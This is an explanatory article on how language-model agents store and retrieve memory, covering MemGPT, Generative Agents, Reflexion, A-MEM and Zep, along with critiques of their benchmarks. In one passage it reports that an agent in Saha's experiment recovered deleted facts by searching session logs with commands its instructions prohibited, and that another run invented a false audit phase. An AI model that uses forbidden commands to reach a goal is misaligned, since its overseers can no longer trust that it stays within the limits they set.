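# Memory in language-model agents: how MemGPT, Generative Agents and Reflexion store, retrieve and reuse it, and whether what they store is reliable

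## What an agent's memory is and what can be asked of it

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a file or sending a message, and the software carries it out and returns the result for the model to continue from. An agent's memory is text or data that the software stores outside the model and can add to the model's input later. Personal assistants use memory to keep a user's preferences from one week to the next, and coding assistants use it to keep notes on a project. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that works out the layout of the codebase again each Monday, then tries the same repair that broke the build the previous Friday.

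### Why a model keeps nothing between calls

What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. These do not change while people use the model, so they hold no record of a conversation. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls models "natively stateless", meaning that each call to the model runs independently of the one before.

The software around a language model makes separate requests look like a continuing chat. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a program calling a Claude model normally sends the whole conversation again with every request. In the guide's example, a two-word greeting takes 12 units of input. After the model has replied and the user has asked a question, the input is 30 units, because the program sends all three messages. The programmer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand. The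 model receives the history as text and has no record of its own to check it against.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their servers. This saves the developer some work, but the model still has to process the earlier text. When a developer chains responses this way, OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input to each new response.

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an English average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with in one request, including both the prompt and the reply. Current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. That is roughly 2,500 pages, based on the figure of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large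 is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

A window of that size can hold all of a long job, and an agent that finishes its task in one session may need no other memory. The next session, though, starts from an empty prompt unless something puts the old text back. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of 100 exchanges is 50,000 tokens long, but by the end the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens of input, because the program resends the earlier exchanges every time. Providers can cache repeated text and often charge less for it, but it still takes up the same room in the window. Accuracy and recall also decline as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot".

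The alternative is to keep most of the text outside the prompt and bring back only the part relevant to the task. The software keeps this text in a memory store, where each item is called an entry. Retrieval means choosing entries and placing them in the prompt.

### Finding an entry by its meaning

A search for exact words would miss an entry about peanuts when the user asks about snacks. Many systems therefore use a separate model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's two current embedding models produce 1,536 or 3,072 numbers per text by default.

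The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

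Suppose each embedding is a list of only two numbers, invented for this example. A user asks for a snack to take on a hike, and the request has the embedding (3, 4). The store holds "User is allergic to peanuts" at (4, 3) and "User's rent is due on Friday" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, since √(9 + 16) = 5.

- Allergy entry: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Rent entry: (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

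The software adds the allergy entry to the prompt and leaves out the rent entry. It has measured only how closely each entry matches in subject, so "User has no allergy to peanuts" would probably score nearly as high.

### The write, manage and read loop

Du describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and formalises it in two equations. At step *t*:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

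Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the new input (such as a user's message or a tool's output), Mₜ is the current memory store, and R is the reading function, which returns the entries that suit the input. The model, π, takes the input, those entries and its current goals gₜ, and produces an action aₜ. In the second equation, U produces the next state of the store from the old store, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward-like signal rₜ. U covers both writing and managing, so two equations describe all three activities. The simplest U would be adding a line to a file. Du expects a good one also to summarise, merge duplicates, rank entries by priority, settle contradictions and sometimes delete entries.

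In the hiker example, xₜ is the request for a snack and R returns the allergy entry. The model suggests crackers, the user replies that crackers are fine, and U may add "User likes crackers". The agent then answers the next request for food using a store that its last answer helped to fill. This loop lets an agent improve with use, but it is also why, in Du's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

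Du compares the store to a belief state. In the theory of decisions under partial information, this is the summary of past observations that an agent acts on when it cannot observe the true state of the world. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that a store of written notes has no equivalent of Bayes' rule, which in the classical theory determines how far each new observation shifts the old belief. When a new observation contradicts an old entry, it may replace the entry, sit next to it or change nothing, depending on how the designer built U.

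Memory entries also differ in kind, and the field borrows its labels from psychology. Episodic memory holds events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds know-how. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes them as "what happened", "what is known" and "how to act". Du gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The agent infers a fact from these three events: "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du's example of know-how is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores each working routine as runnable code.

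Each kind of memory can fail in a different way. A record of an event is false if the agent misrecorded it. An inferred fact can be false even if the agent recorded every event behind it correctly. For example, the user may have wanted that date format for only one client. A stored routine is not really true or false, but it can stop working when the software it calls changes.

### Three designs from 2023

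Most later systems build on three designs that appeared within seven months of one another. In *Reflexion* (March 2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues had an agent attempt a task and, after a failure, write itself advice for the next attempt. The advice goes into the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. Shinn and colleagues call this text a self-reflection, though "lesson" is a plainer word. They class it as episodic memory, but much of it is know-how.

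*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) followed in April with a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character has a running list of observations, written in ordinary English, about what it perceived and did. The software selects entries from this list to guide what the character does next. From time to time, the model also draws a general conclusion, called a reflection, from several entries and stores it as a new entry.

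*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, October 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. In MemGPT, the model itself calls functions that move text between the prompt and outside storage. The pressing problem was space, since GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens at release, or about 140 short chat messages by the paper's estimate.

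### Four questions to ask of an entry

Bad answers from an agent with a memory look much the same whatever caused them. Du suggests checking in turn the write step, the compression of older text, retrieval, and the model's reasoning over what it retrieved. A single memory entry raises four questions, each with its own kind of check.

1. Did the system store it? A tester can look in the store.
2. Did retrieval find it? The prompt shows whether the entry was there when the model answered.
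3. Did it help? This takes a comparison of the same task with and without the entry.
4. Is it true? Here the tester has to compare the entry with what happened, and so needs some record other than the entry itself.

An entry fails the fourth question if it misstates what happened, goes beyond what its source supports, or was once right but is now out of date. Here, "reliability of content" means having none of these faults.

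Suppose a user tells an assistant that her sister is coming for the weekend and cannot eat peanuts, and asks what to cook. The assistant answers well and then stores "User is allergic to peanuts". A month later the user asks for a snack to take on a hike. The entry passes the first question because it is in the store, and the second because retrieval ranks it at the top. It may even seem to pass the third, because the user gets a sensible list of nut-free snacks and has no reason to complain. But the entry is false, because it is her sister who has the allergy. The error becomes dangerous when the user asks for sweets to post to her sister and the assistant, which has no entry about the sister's allergy, suggests peanut brittle.

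A tester could find this error only by comparing the stored entry with the original conversation, if the system has kept it. If the tester asks the assistant what the user is allergic to, it answers "peanuts", which matches the entry. Du recommends ranking a user's own statements above an agent's inferences, but this entry came from a user's message and could easily be labelled as the user's own statement.

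*Ground Truth First* (2026) found mistakes of this sort when it tested memory systems on users whose histories came from a script, so that the testers knew what each store ought to contain. The more careful of two writing methods captured 84.5% of the facts, with 4.0 errors per audit, while the cheaper one captured 74.6%, with 8.5. The remaining errors included distorted dates and reasons, as well as misattribution, the fault in the peanut entry. The system later missed 1.6% of the questions about facts it had written cleanly, compared with 24.2% of those about facts that were distorted or absent. That is a strong association, but the second group combines missing facts with distorted ones, so the figure does not isolate the effect of false entries.

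*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that agents can also combine individually plausible facts into a memory that the history does not support, and that such a memory can be harder to reject when the evidence is scattered across the history. In the peanut case, a checker would find evidence of a peanut allergy, so it would also have to identify who had the allergy.

A memory entry can also be true but fail to help. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that knows of a user's pollen allergy but recommends a spring picnic in an open field. To find out why this happens, the researchers retried 722 cases in which an agent using the memory system Mem0 knew a preference but did not act on it, giving the model more help at each step. They first gave it the relevant part of the dialogue. If it then acted correctly, the fault was in retrieval. If not, they stated the preference outright.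 If the model now succeeded, it had earlier failed to extract the preference from the dialogue, and if it still went wrong, it had failed to apply the preference.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents defer too readily to their memories. In 61–62% of the errors made by three memory systems, the system had already retrieved the relevant entry. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, since some of the tasks deliberately include a memory that conflicts with other evidence. Even so, a high retrieval score is weak evidence that an agent will answer correctly.

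*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) comes close to a full set of checks. A second model judges whether each retrieved entry is relevant to the question. It then compares the agent's answers with and without memory against the correct answer, and classes the memory as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. If at least one relevant entry was in the prompt and the answer was still wrong, the case counts as a utilization failure, which the paper attributes to the model's reasoning. No step checks an entry against what actually happened. Suppose an entry falsely records that the user cannot eat peanuts, and she asks which member of her family cannot. The assistant answers that she cannot, whereas without memory it would have said that it did not know. Both answers are wrong, so the memory counts as neutral. The false entry is clearly relevant, so the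 error would most likely count as a utilization failure. A developer who went by that label would work on the model's reasoning, which was correct given the entry, and leave the false entry in the store.

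## Deciding what stays in the prompt and what is stored outside it

Text in the prompt takes up room on every call, but the model cannot use text stored outside it until that text is retrieved. In MemGPT, the model itself makes most of the decisions about what to keep in the prompt and what to store.

### The analogy with virtual memory

Packer and colleagues borrowed virtual memory from operating systems, a technique that lets a computer run programs that need more memory than it has. As Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, the operating system divides a program's memory into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and keeps a table of where each page is, either in fast main memory or on disk. When the program tries to use a page that is on disk, it triggers a page fault. The operating system then copies the page into main memory, updates the table and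 lets the program continue.

MemGPT treats the prompt like a computer's main memory and databases outside the model like its disk. The analogy fails when information is missing. A program asks for a page by its address, so the computer always detects a missing page (a page fault), but a model has no address for a fact that has left its prompt. If a user's remark about her sister's peanut allergy is no longer in the prompt, nothing alerts the model when she asks for a recipe, and it may answer without considering the allergy. MemGPT can recover the fact only if the model searches for it.

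### The parts of MemGPT

The prompt has three parts:

- The system instructions describe the levels of memory and the functions for using them. The model cannot change this text.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for key facts about the user and about the character the agent is playing. The model can rewrite it, but only through function calls.
- The message queue holds the recent conversation, along with notices from the software and the results of function calls. At its head is a running summary of older messages that no longer fit.

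Two databases lie outside the prompt. The software copies every message into recall storage, so saving the full conversation does not depend on the model. Archival storage holds texts of any length, such as uploaded documents or notes that the model decides to keep.

A function call is output in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs. Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)*, documentation from the company that MemGPT's creators founded, lists the functions. The model edits the working context with `core_memory_append` and `core_memory_replace`. It searches recall storage with `conversation_search`, adds to the archive with `archival_memory_insert`, and searches the archive with `archival_memory_search`. It also replies to the user through a function call, `send_message`. Search results arrive one page at a time so that they do not take up too much of the context window. If a call fails,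 for instance because the working context is full, the model receives the error message and can try something else.

The software runs the model whenever an event occurs, such as a message from the user, a warning that the prompt is filling up, a notice that the user has finished uploading a document, or a timer. After a function call, the model normally stops until the next event. If the model adds `request_heartbeat=true` to the call, the software runs it again as soon as the function finishes.

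Suppose the user asks what to cook for her sister. The model might search the conversation for "sister", find nothing useful on the first page of results, and ask for the second page, which contains the remark about peanuts. It could then copy the remark into the working context and send its reply. Every call before the reply must request a heartbeat.

### One overflow, step by step

In 2023, GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens. Packer and colleagues give example thresholds of 70% of the window for a warning and 100% for a flush, which removes messages amounting to half the window. To estimate how many messages fit, they assume 1,000 tokens of fixed text and about 50 tokens per message.

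1. After 95 messages the prompt holds 5,750 tokens, just over the warning level of 5,734. The software adds a warning to the queue, and the model can now save anything important to the working context or the archive.
2. After 144 messages the prompt would hold 8,200 tokens, which is over the limit. In practice the flush has to come a little sooner, because the window must also hold the model's reply.
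3. The software removes the oldest 4,096 tokens, or about 82 messages, and replaces them with a summary. If the summary takes 300 tokens, the prompt is down to about 4,400 tokens, made up of the fixed text, the summary and the latest 62 messages.
4. The next flush comes about 76 messages later. MemGPT writes the second summary from the first summary and the newly removed messages.

Suppose the user mentioned her sister's allergy in message 10. If the model copied the allergy into working context when it got the warning, it stays in every later prompt. Otherwise, once the first flush removes message 10, the allergy stays in the prompt only if the summary includes it. If the first summary leaves it out, the second will too, because MemGPT doesn't reread message 10 to write it. The user's exact words are still in recall storage, but the model has to search for them.

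### The experiments

The best-known test of MemGPT is deep memory retrieval. It uses an existing dataset of conversations in which two people, each playing a consistent character, chatted over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For each conversation, Packer and colleagues had a language model write one question that a participant could answer only by remembering the earlier chat, such as where the two had lunch after surfing. A second model judged the answers.

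| Model | Summary of the conversation | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The size of these gains depends a good deal on how the comparison was set up. Models without MemGPT saw only a summary that left out much of the detail, whereas MemGPT could search every message. Packer and colleagues also told the baseline models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, but told MemGPT to make a best guess. The judge was told to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the correct one. In one of its examples, the correct answer is a shell necklace, and a reply listing a surfboard, a mug, "the necklace" and some coasters counts as correct. A reply saying that the speaker doesn't remember counts as wrong. A guess was therefore more likely to be marked correct than an abstention,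 and only MemGPT had been told to guess. This may also explain why, without MemGPT, GPT-4 scored below the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, if GPT-4 followed the instruction to abstain more often.

Putting the whole conversation in the prompt would have been a stronger baseline. Sixty messages of 50 tokens make 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily in GPT-4's window. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this baseline on the same 500 conversations. GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.4% with the full conversation in its prompt, one percentage point above MemGPT's published result. With a summary of each session it scored 78.6%, more than twice the 35.3% that Packer and colleagues reported for their summary baseline. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so a difference of one point, or five questions, means little.

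Rasmussen and colleagues work for Zep, a company that sells a competing memory system of the same name. The system scored 94.8% on deep memory retrieval, only two questions better than putting the full conversation in the prompt, and they conclude that the test is inadequate. Each question requires a single fact, and some describe things in terms that the speakers never used, such as a "weird hobby". The test does show that GPT-4 could find nearly everything it needed by searching when the question referred explicitly to an earlier conversation and the instructions named the search function.

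Packer and colleagues also tested MemGPT on 50 factual questions, with Wikipedia articles as the source. The baseline models received a fixed number of articles chosen by embedding similarity. MemGPT used the same kind of search but could page through the results without a fixed limit. Paging mattered because the right article often came after the first dozen results. MemGPT's accuracy did not depend on how many articles would fit in the prompt, but it often stopped paging before reaching the right one. It did much worse with GPT-3.5, which was poor at calling functions.

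The instructions for MemGPT and the baselines were again uneven. MemGPT's prompt stated that the answer would always be in the archive and included an instruction to keep searching. The baselines' prompt stated that they would get credit for replying "INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION" when the articles did not contain the answer, but the judge's instructions were to mark that reply as incorrect.

The third test, nested key lookup, shows chained function calls most clearly. It uses 140 key-value pairs made of long random identifiers. Some values are themselves keys, so the model has to keep looking up each value it finds until it reaches one that is not a key. Packer and colleagues tried up to four levels of nesting, with 30 arrangements of the data. Without MemGPT, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 0% at one level, and that of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0% by three. Nesting did not affect MemGPT with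 GPT-4, but with the other two models MemGPT began to fail at two levels because it did too few lookups.

All 140 pairs come to about 8,000 tokens, so they fit in the baseline's window. The advantage here came from working in several steps rather than from extra storage. Any agent that could look up keys repeatedly might do as well, even without tiered memory.

In a smaller experiment, MemGPT wrote opening messages for new chat sessions. With GPT-4, its messages scored 0.868 for similarity to stored facts about the user, compared with 0.800 for messages written by people. The higher score doesn't show that users would find MemGPT's messages more engaging, and a person might reasonably greet a friend without mentioning any of those facts.

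### How the design stands in 2026

Letta now uses the name MemGPT for the design pattern and Letta for its software. The pattern has changed as models have improved. In October 2025 Letta introduced a design without heartbeats or `send_message`, because model makers now train models to chain tool calls and decide when to stop. In 2026 Letta announced that it would also remove memory functions such as `core_memory_replace`. Its agents now keep their memory in ordinary text files and edit them with general-purpose commands. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, records each change, according to Letta's announcement of the file system.

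These changes kept the division into tiers. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the software includes every file from the `system/` folder in the prompt on every turn and leaves other files outside. An agent adds a fact to the prompt by moving it into that folder, much as a MemGPT agent would copy it into the working context.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory file. People write instructions in `CLAUDE.md` files, and the agent writes its own notes in a separate folder, which contains an index, `MEMORY.md`, and topic files. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens a topic file only when it decides it needs one.

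When the index approaches its limit, the software reminds the model to shorten it, similar to MemGPT's warning at 70%. If the index goes over the limit, the software still saves it but returns an error, because the next session will not load anything past the cut-off. A note could therefore be on disk while its line in the index never reaches the prompt.

Coding agents also replace old messages with a summary when a session grows too long, a process most makers call compaction. Claude Code then reloads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important information to files before compaction, which is similar to MemGPT's warning.

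Consumer assistants rely less on the model's own searches. ChatGPT has two sources of memory, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Saved memories are details the user has asked it to keep, and chat history is information drawn from past conversations. Since April 2025, chat history has covered all of a user's past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of them. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selects what to keep. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for the latest version, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

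### What longer context windows change

With a window of a million tokens and messages of 50 tokens, MemGPT's 70% warning would come after nearly 14,000 messages. Many chat assistants will never reach that point, and for a short history, the simplest design, keeping everything in the prompt, is often the most accurate. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) compared full histories with memory systems on up to 150 conversations. On questions that drew on several messages, models with the full history in the prompt reached 70–82% accuracy, compared with 30–45% for the memory system Mem0. The full history was clearly the better choice for the first 30 conversations and workable up to about 150, after which cost and delay became prohibitive.

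*Memori* (2026) presents another memory system and reports the same ranking on a different set of long conversations. The model scored 87.52% with the full history in its prompt, 81.95% with Memori and 62.47% with Mem0. Developers of a memory system have little reason to favor the full history, so the result is fairly good evidence that leaving text out loses information.

With longer histories, storing the history outside the prompt and retrieving parts of it can work better than including everything. Rasmussen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on histories averaging 115,000 tokens, which still fitted in its context window. It scored 60.2% with the full history in the prompt and 71.2% with about 1,600 tokens selected by Zep, and the typical response time fell from 28.9 seconds to 2.6. The full history still gave better results on questions about what the assistant itself had said, with 94.6%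 against Zep's 80.4%, probably because Zep's selection had dropped some of those details. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may cope better with prompts of that length.

A designer with a large context window can also retrieve more of the stored text without including all of it. Andreev (2026), in *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, varied both the amount of retrieved text and the number of layers in the memory. Raising the amount from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens improved accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, while adding layers did not consistently improve it. In Andreev's Production condition, accuracy levelled off beyond 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the cost per correct answer kept rising. For a system that retrieves only a few short entries, retrieving more text may therefore help more than building a more elaborate store.

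Keeping text out of the prompt still saves tokens. According to course slides from UT Austin, text that always loads uses tokens in every session, whereas text fetched on demand uses them only on the turns that need it. A 2,000-token memory file adds two million tokens over a thousand sessions, even if only ten of them use it. A larger window also doesn't settle which of two statements is current. If a user once preferred trains and now prefers to fly, the full history contains both remarks, and the model has to work out which one to follow.

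### Letting the model or the program manage memory

MemGPT's software saves every message and issues warnings, but the model decides what to copy into the working context and when to search. This helps with questions that nobody anticipated, because the model can try several search terms or use one result to find the next, as in the nested lookup test. It can also recognise from "my sister's coming again" that it should check what she can eat. But it may not check, and the deep memory retrieval test could hardly reveal this, because each question was a request to remember something.

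Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on a task that did not call for remembering anything. The agent had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source software project. Before the run, Saha put four useful notes in a memory store, connected the tools for reading it and included guidance on using them. The agent worked for 114 turns without making any memory calls. In five other runs that began with empty stores, it wrote at most one note per run.

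Saha also tried having the surrounding program deliver the notes. Each note can carry a condition, such as the agent opening a particular file, and the program inserts the note when that condition is met. In two runs, a warning about one file arrived when the agent first opened that file, and the program never inserted a note at the wrong time. These runs took 95 and 102 turns, compared with 114 for the run that left the agent to read the notes itself. Saha does not claim an effect from so few runs and estimates that a reliable figure would need 15 to 20 runs of each kind.

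All twelve graded runs in the study completed the feature and passed its tests, including those without any memory. The agent could find what it needed in the code, so ignoring the notes was not necessarily a mistake. The zero calls in 114 turns also come from a single run, but they show that a model may not search a well-stocked store even with clear instructions.

In a second experiment, the agent could not easily find the information elsewhere. Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ten invented facts in a file and then deleted the file. The agent then audited 64 source files, a job long enough to force more than a hundred compactions. Without a memory store, 106 of the 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts. The other two contained all ten, but only because a search had happened to bring them back into the prompt shortly before. In the run with a store, the program inserted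 the facts after each of the 138 compactions, adding about 240 tokens each time.

Both final reports listed all ten facts, so a tester who looked only at the output would have seen no difference. The agent without a store had recovered the facts by searching the software's session logs on disk, using commands that its instructions prohibited.

The run with a store cost 36% more and produced a less complete audit, finding 70% of the items it should have listed, compared with 93% in the other run. The comparison is unfair because the software's limits forced Saha to let that agent read less text at a time. But the store also held only the ten facts, so the agent's progress through the audit was recorded only in the summaries. The agent lost its place and invented a "Phase 52" covering files 203 to 206, although the audit had sixteen phases and 64 files. The summaries then carried this false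 numbering forward.

Saha wrote both the memory system and the test, and ran the second experiment once with a store and once without. The 138 deliveries are still a convincing check on the mechanism, since a program that inserts text by rule should do so every time. But they are weak evidence of how well an agent would choose what to store, because Saha wrote all ten entries.

Having the program insert entries also has weaknesses. A rule that inserts the peanut note whenever the user mentions cooking would miss a request for a birthday present for her sister. A broader rule would put the note into many prompts where it is irrelevant, and a tight budget can exclude a useful entry. In Saha's coding runs, the list had room for only three of the four notes. If an entry is false, a program that inserts it at the start of every session will repeat the error each time. Saha's system labels each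 note as written by an AI and in need of checking, and adds a warning if the file the note concerns has since changed.

In Letta and Claude Code, the program always loads a small set of text, and the model looks up the rest. Facts that the agent must not miss, such as an allergy or a ban on deleting files, belong in the text that is always loaded.

### Signs that the division is failing

When an agent misses a fact that is in its store, the log of function calls helps to show why. If the model never searched, the remedy is to load the entry automatically or tie its retrieval to a condition. If it searched once and stopped, as MemGPT did with the Wikipedia articles, it may need instructions to keep looking or better-ranked results.

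Repeated work is another sign. In nine of Saha's coding runs, the agent reread material 61 times, and in 24 of those cases a compaction had occurred between the two readings. An agent that opens the same configuration file after every compaction probably needs a note of the file's contents. If a user has to repeat an instruction late in a long session, the instruction was probably only in the conversation, and the summary dropped it.

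## Choosing which memories to retrieve

More stored entries usually match an agent's search than fit in the prompt, so the software needs a rule for ranking them. The best-known rule comes from Generative Agents. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) says that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it.

### The memory stream

Park and colleagues call each character's running list its memory stream. Each entry contains text, the time it was created and the time it was last accessed. Entries for Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, include "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". The stream also holds the character's plans and reflections, which the software ranks the same way as observations.

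Summarising the whole stream worked poorly. When the model had only a summary of Isabella's experiences, its answer to a question about her passions was vague, covering collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. With a selection of entries instead, its answer included making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

The software often writes the search query itself. For example, when John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the software runs two searches, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results, and the software adds the summary to the prompt for deciding whether John should react.

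### The retrieval score

The software scores every entry on three counts:

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the software creates the entry. The prompt asks how poignant the memory is, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
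- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the query.

These numbers have different ranges, so the software rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then adds the three rescaled values. The formula allows a different weight for each, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt until it is full.

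Suppose an assistant uses this score and a user asks what she could bake for her sister. The store holds three entries:

- A: "User's sister cannot eat peanuts", last retrieved 30 hours ago, importance 6, similarity 0.80
- B: "User asked for a weather forecast", last retrieved 1 hour ago, importance 2, similarity 0.20
- C: "User's sister loves peanut brittle", last retrieved 10 hours ago, importance 5, similarity 0.70

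| Entry | Recency (rescaled) | Importance (rescaled) | Relevance (rescaled) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.860 (0) | 6 (1) | 0.80 (1) | 2.00 |
| B | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.20 (0) | 1.00 |
| C | 0.951 (0.674) | 5 (0.750) | 0.70 (0.833) | 2.26 |

C ranks first, although A scores highest on both importance and relevance. If the prompt has room for only one entry, the model will read that the sister loves peanut brittle but not that she cannot eat peanuts.

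Much of this result comes from the rescaling. Recency takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to fall by half, so the raw values for A and C are close. Rescaling makes the small gap between the oldest and newest entries count as much as the whole range of importance. It also makes each entry's score depend on the other entries in the store. Without B, the weather entry, A would score 2 and C would score 1, so including B reverses their order even though B itself cannot come first.

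Other versions of the formula give different rankings. *Time-Weighted Retriever*, part of the documentation for LangChain, a library of agent-building tools, describes a version that adds recency to similarity without rescaling them or including an importance rating. If recency decays at the same rate as in Generative Agents, A scores 1.66 and C scores 1.65.

### Why a false entry can keep winning

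If the user's brother loves peanut brittle and the model recorded the wrong sibling, C is false. It still scores 2.26, because no term in the formula measures whether an entry is true.

Retrieving C also raises its score for next time, because the software resets the time of last access. If only C fits in the prompt and the user asks again an hour later, C has the highest recency of the three and scores 2.58 while A stays at 2.00, so C's lead more than doubles without any new evidence in its favour. LangChain notes the same effect in its own retriever, where often-used entries "remain 'fresh' and score higher". This suits conversation, where the next subject is often the same as the last. If the prompt had room for several entries, A's access time would be reset too, so the effect mainly hurts entries that score just too low to be retrieved.

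Importance has a different weakness: the model rates each entry only once, when the software creates it. If the sister later goes to hospital after eating nuts, the model may rate that event 9, but entry A stays at 6. Poignancy is also a doubtful guide for an assistant, because a dietary restriction that the user mentions in passing may matter more to her next request than a break-up. A false report of a break-up would also presumably get the same high rating as a true one.

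A designer could add a fourth term for reliability, but the system would need evidence to base it on, such as the message an entry came from.

### Two failures in the simulated town

Park and colleagues found that characters sometimes failed to retrieve memories they had stored. Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but when asked about the election he replied that he hadn't been following it closely. When Tom was asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, yet he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening!" The software had retrieved his plan for the conversation but not the entry recording that he had heard about the party.

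Retrieval also became harder as the characters' memories grew. Park and colleagues suggest tuning the functions for recency, importance and relevance, which might have helped Rajiv if the entry about Sam had scored just too low to be retrieved. Tuning seems less likely to fix Tom's problem, because the formula scores each entry separately and can't account for one entry making little sense without another.

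### Linking related notes

A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a memory system that connects such entries. It is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short notes that refer to one another. Each note holds the original text and its time, and the model adds keywords, tags and a description of the context. The note's embedding covers both the original and the added text, so a note about peanut brittle could match a search about diet if the model had tagged it as related to diet.

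When a new note arrives, the software finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model decides which of them to link to it. The model can also revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes. These revisions keep the older notes up to date, but a false new note could distort the descriptions of true ones. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code calls the model twice for each new note, once to write it and once to choose links and make revisions. Retrieval needs no model call because the software runs a similarity search and follows the links.

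In Tom's case, a link from his plan to the invitation could have brought both into the prompt. Links could also help with the peanut entries. If the model had linked A and C, a search that found C would also return A, and the conflict between them would at least be visible in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo, a dataset of conversations with up to 35 sessions each. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. On questions that drew on several sessions, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.85 with A-MEM, 25.52 with MemGPT and 18.41 with the whole conversation in its prompt. A-MEM used about 2,500 tokens per question, compared with about 17,000 for each of the other two.

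A-MEM's advantage was much smaller on questions about a single session, where it scored 27.02 and MemGPT 26.65. On questions that the conversation could not answer, the model did best when given the whole conversation, scoring 69.23 against 50.03 with A-MEM. This makes sense, since a model that sees only a few notes can't easily tell whether a fact is missing from the conversation or only from those notes.

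### Giving facts dates

Links do not show which of two conflicting facts is current. Rasmussen and colleagues' Zep, the commercial system that outperformed full histories on long conversations, handles this by storing dated facts in a graph. It keeps each original message as an "episode". A model reads the message with the four before it and extracts entities, such as people and places, and facts that connect them, such as who works for whom. Zep also groups closely connected entities and writes a summary of each group.

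Each fact can have four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it as out of date. Suppose a user once preferred trains but now prefers to fly. A model compares the new fact with related older ones, detects the contradiction and records that the old preference ended when the new one began. Zep keeps the old fact, so an agent could still answer a question about how the user liked to travel last year.

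When facts conflict, Zep always favors the newer information. This works when a preference has changed, but not when the newer information is wrong. If C entered the store after A and the model judged the two to conflict, Zep could mark the sister's real allergy as having ended.

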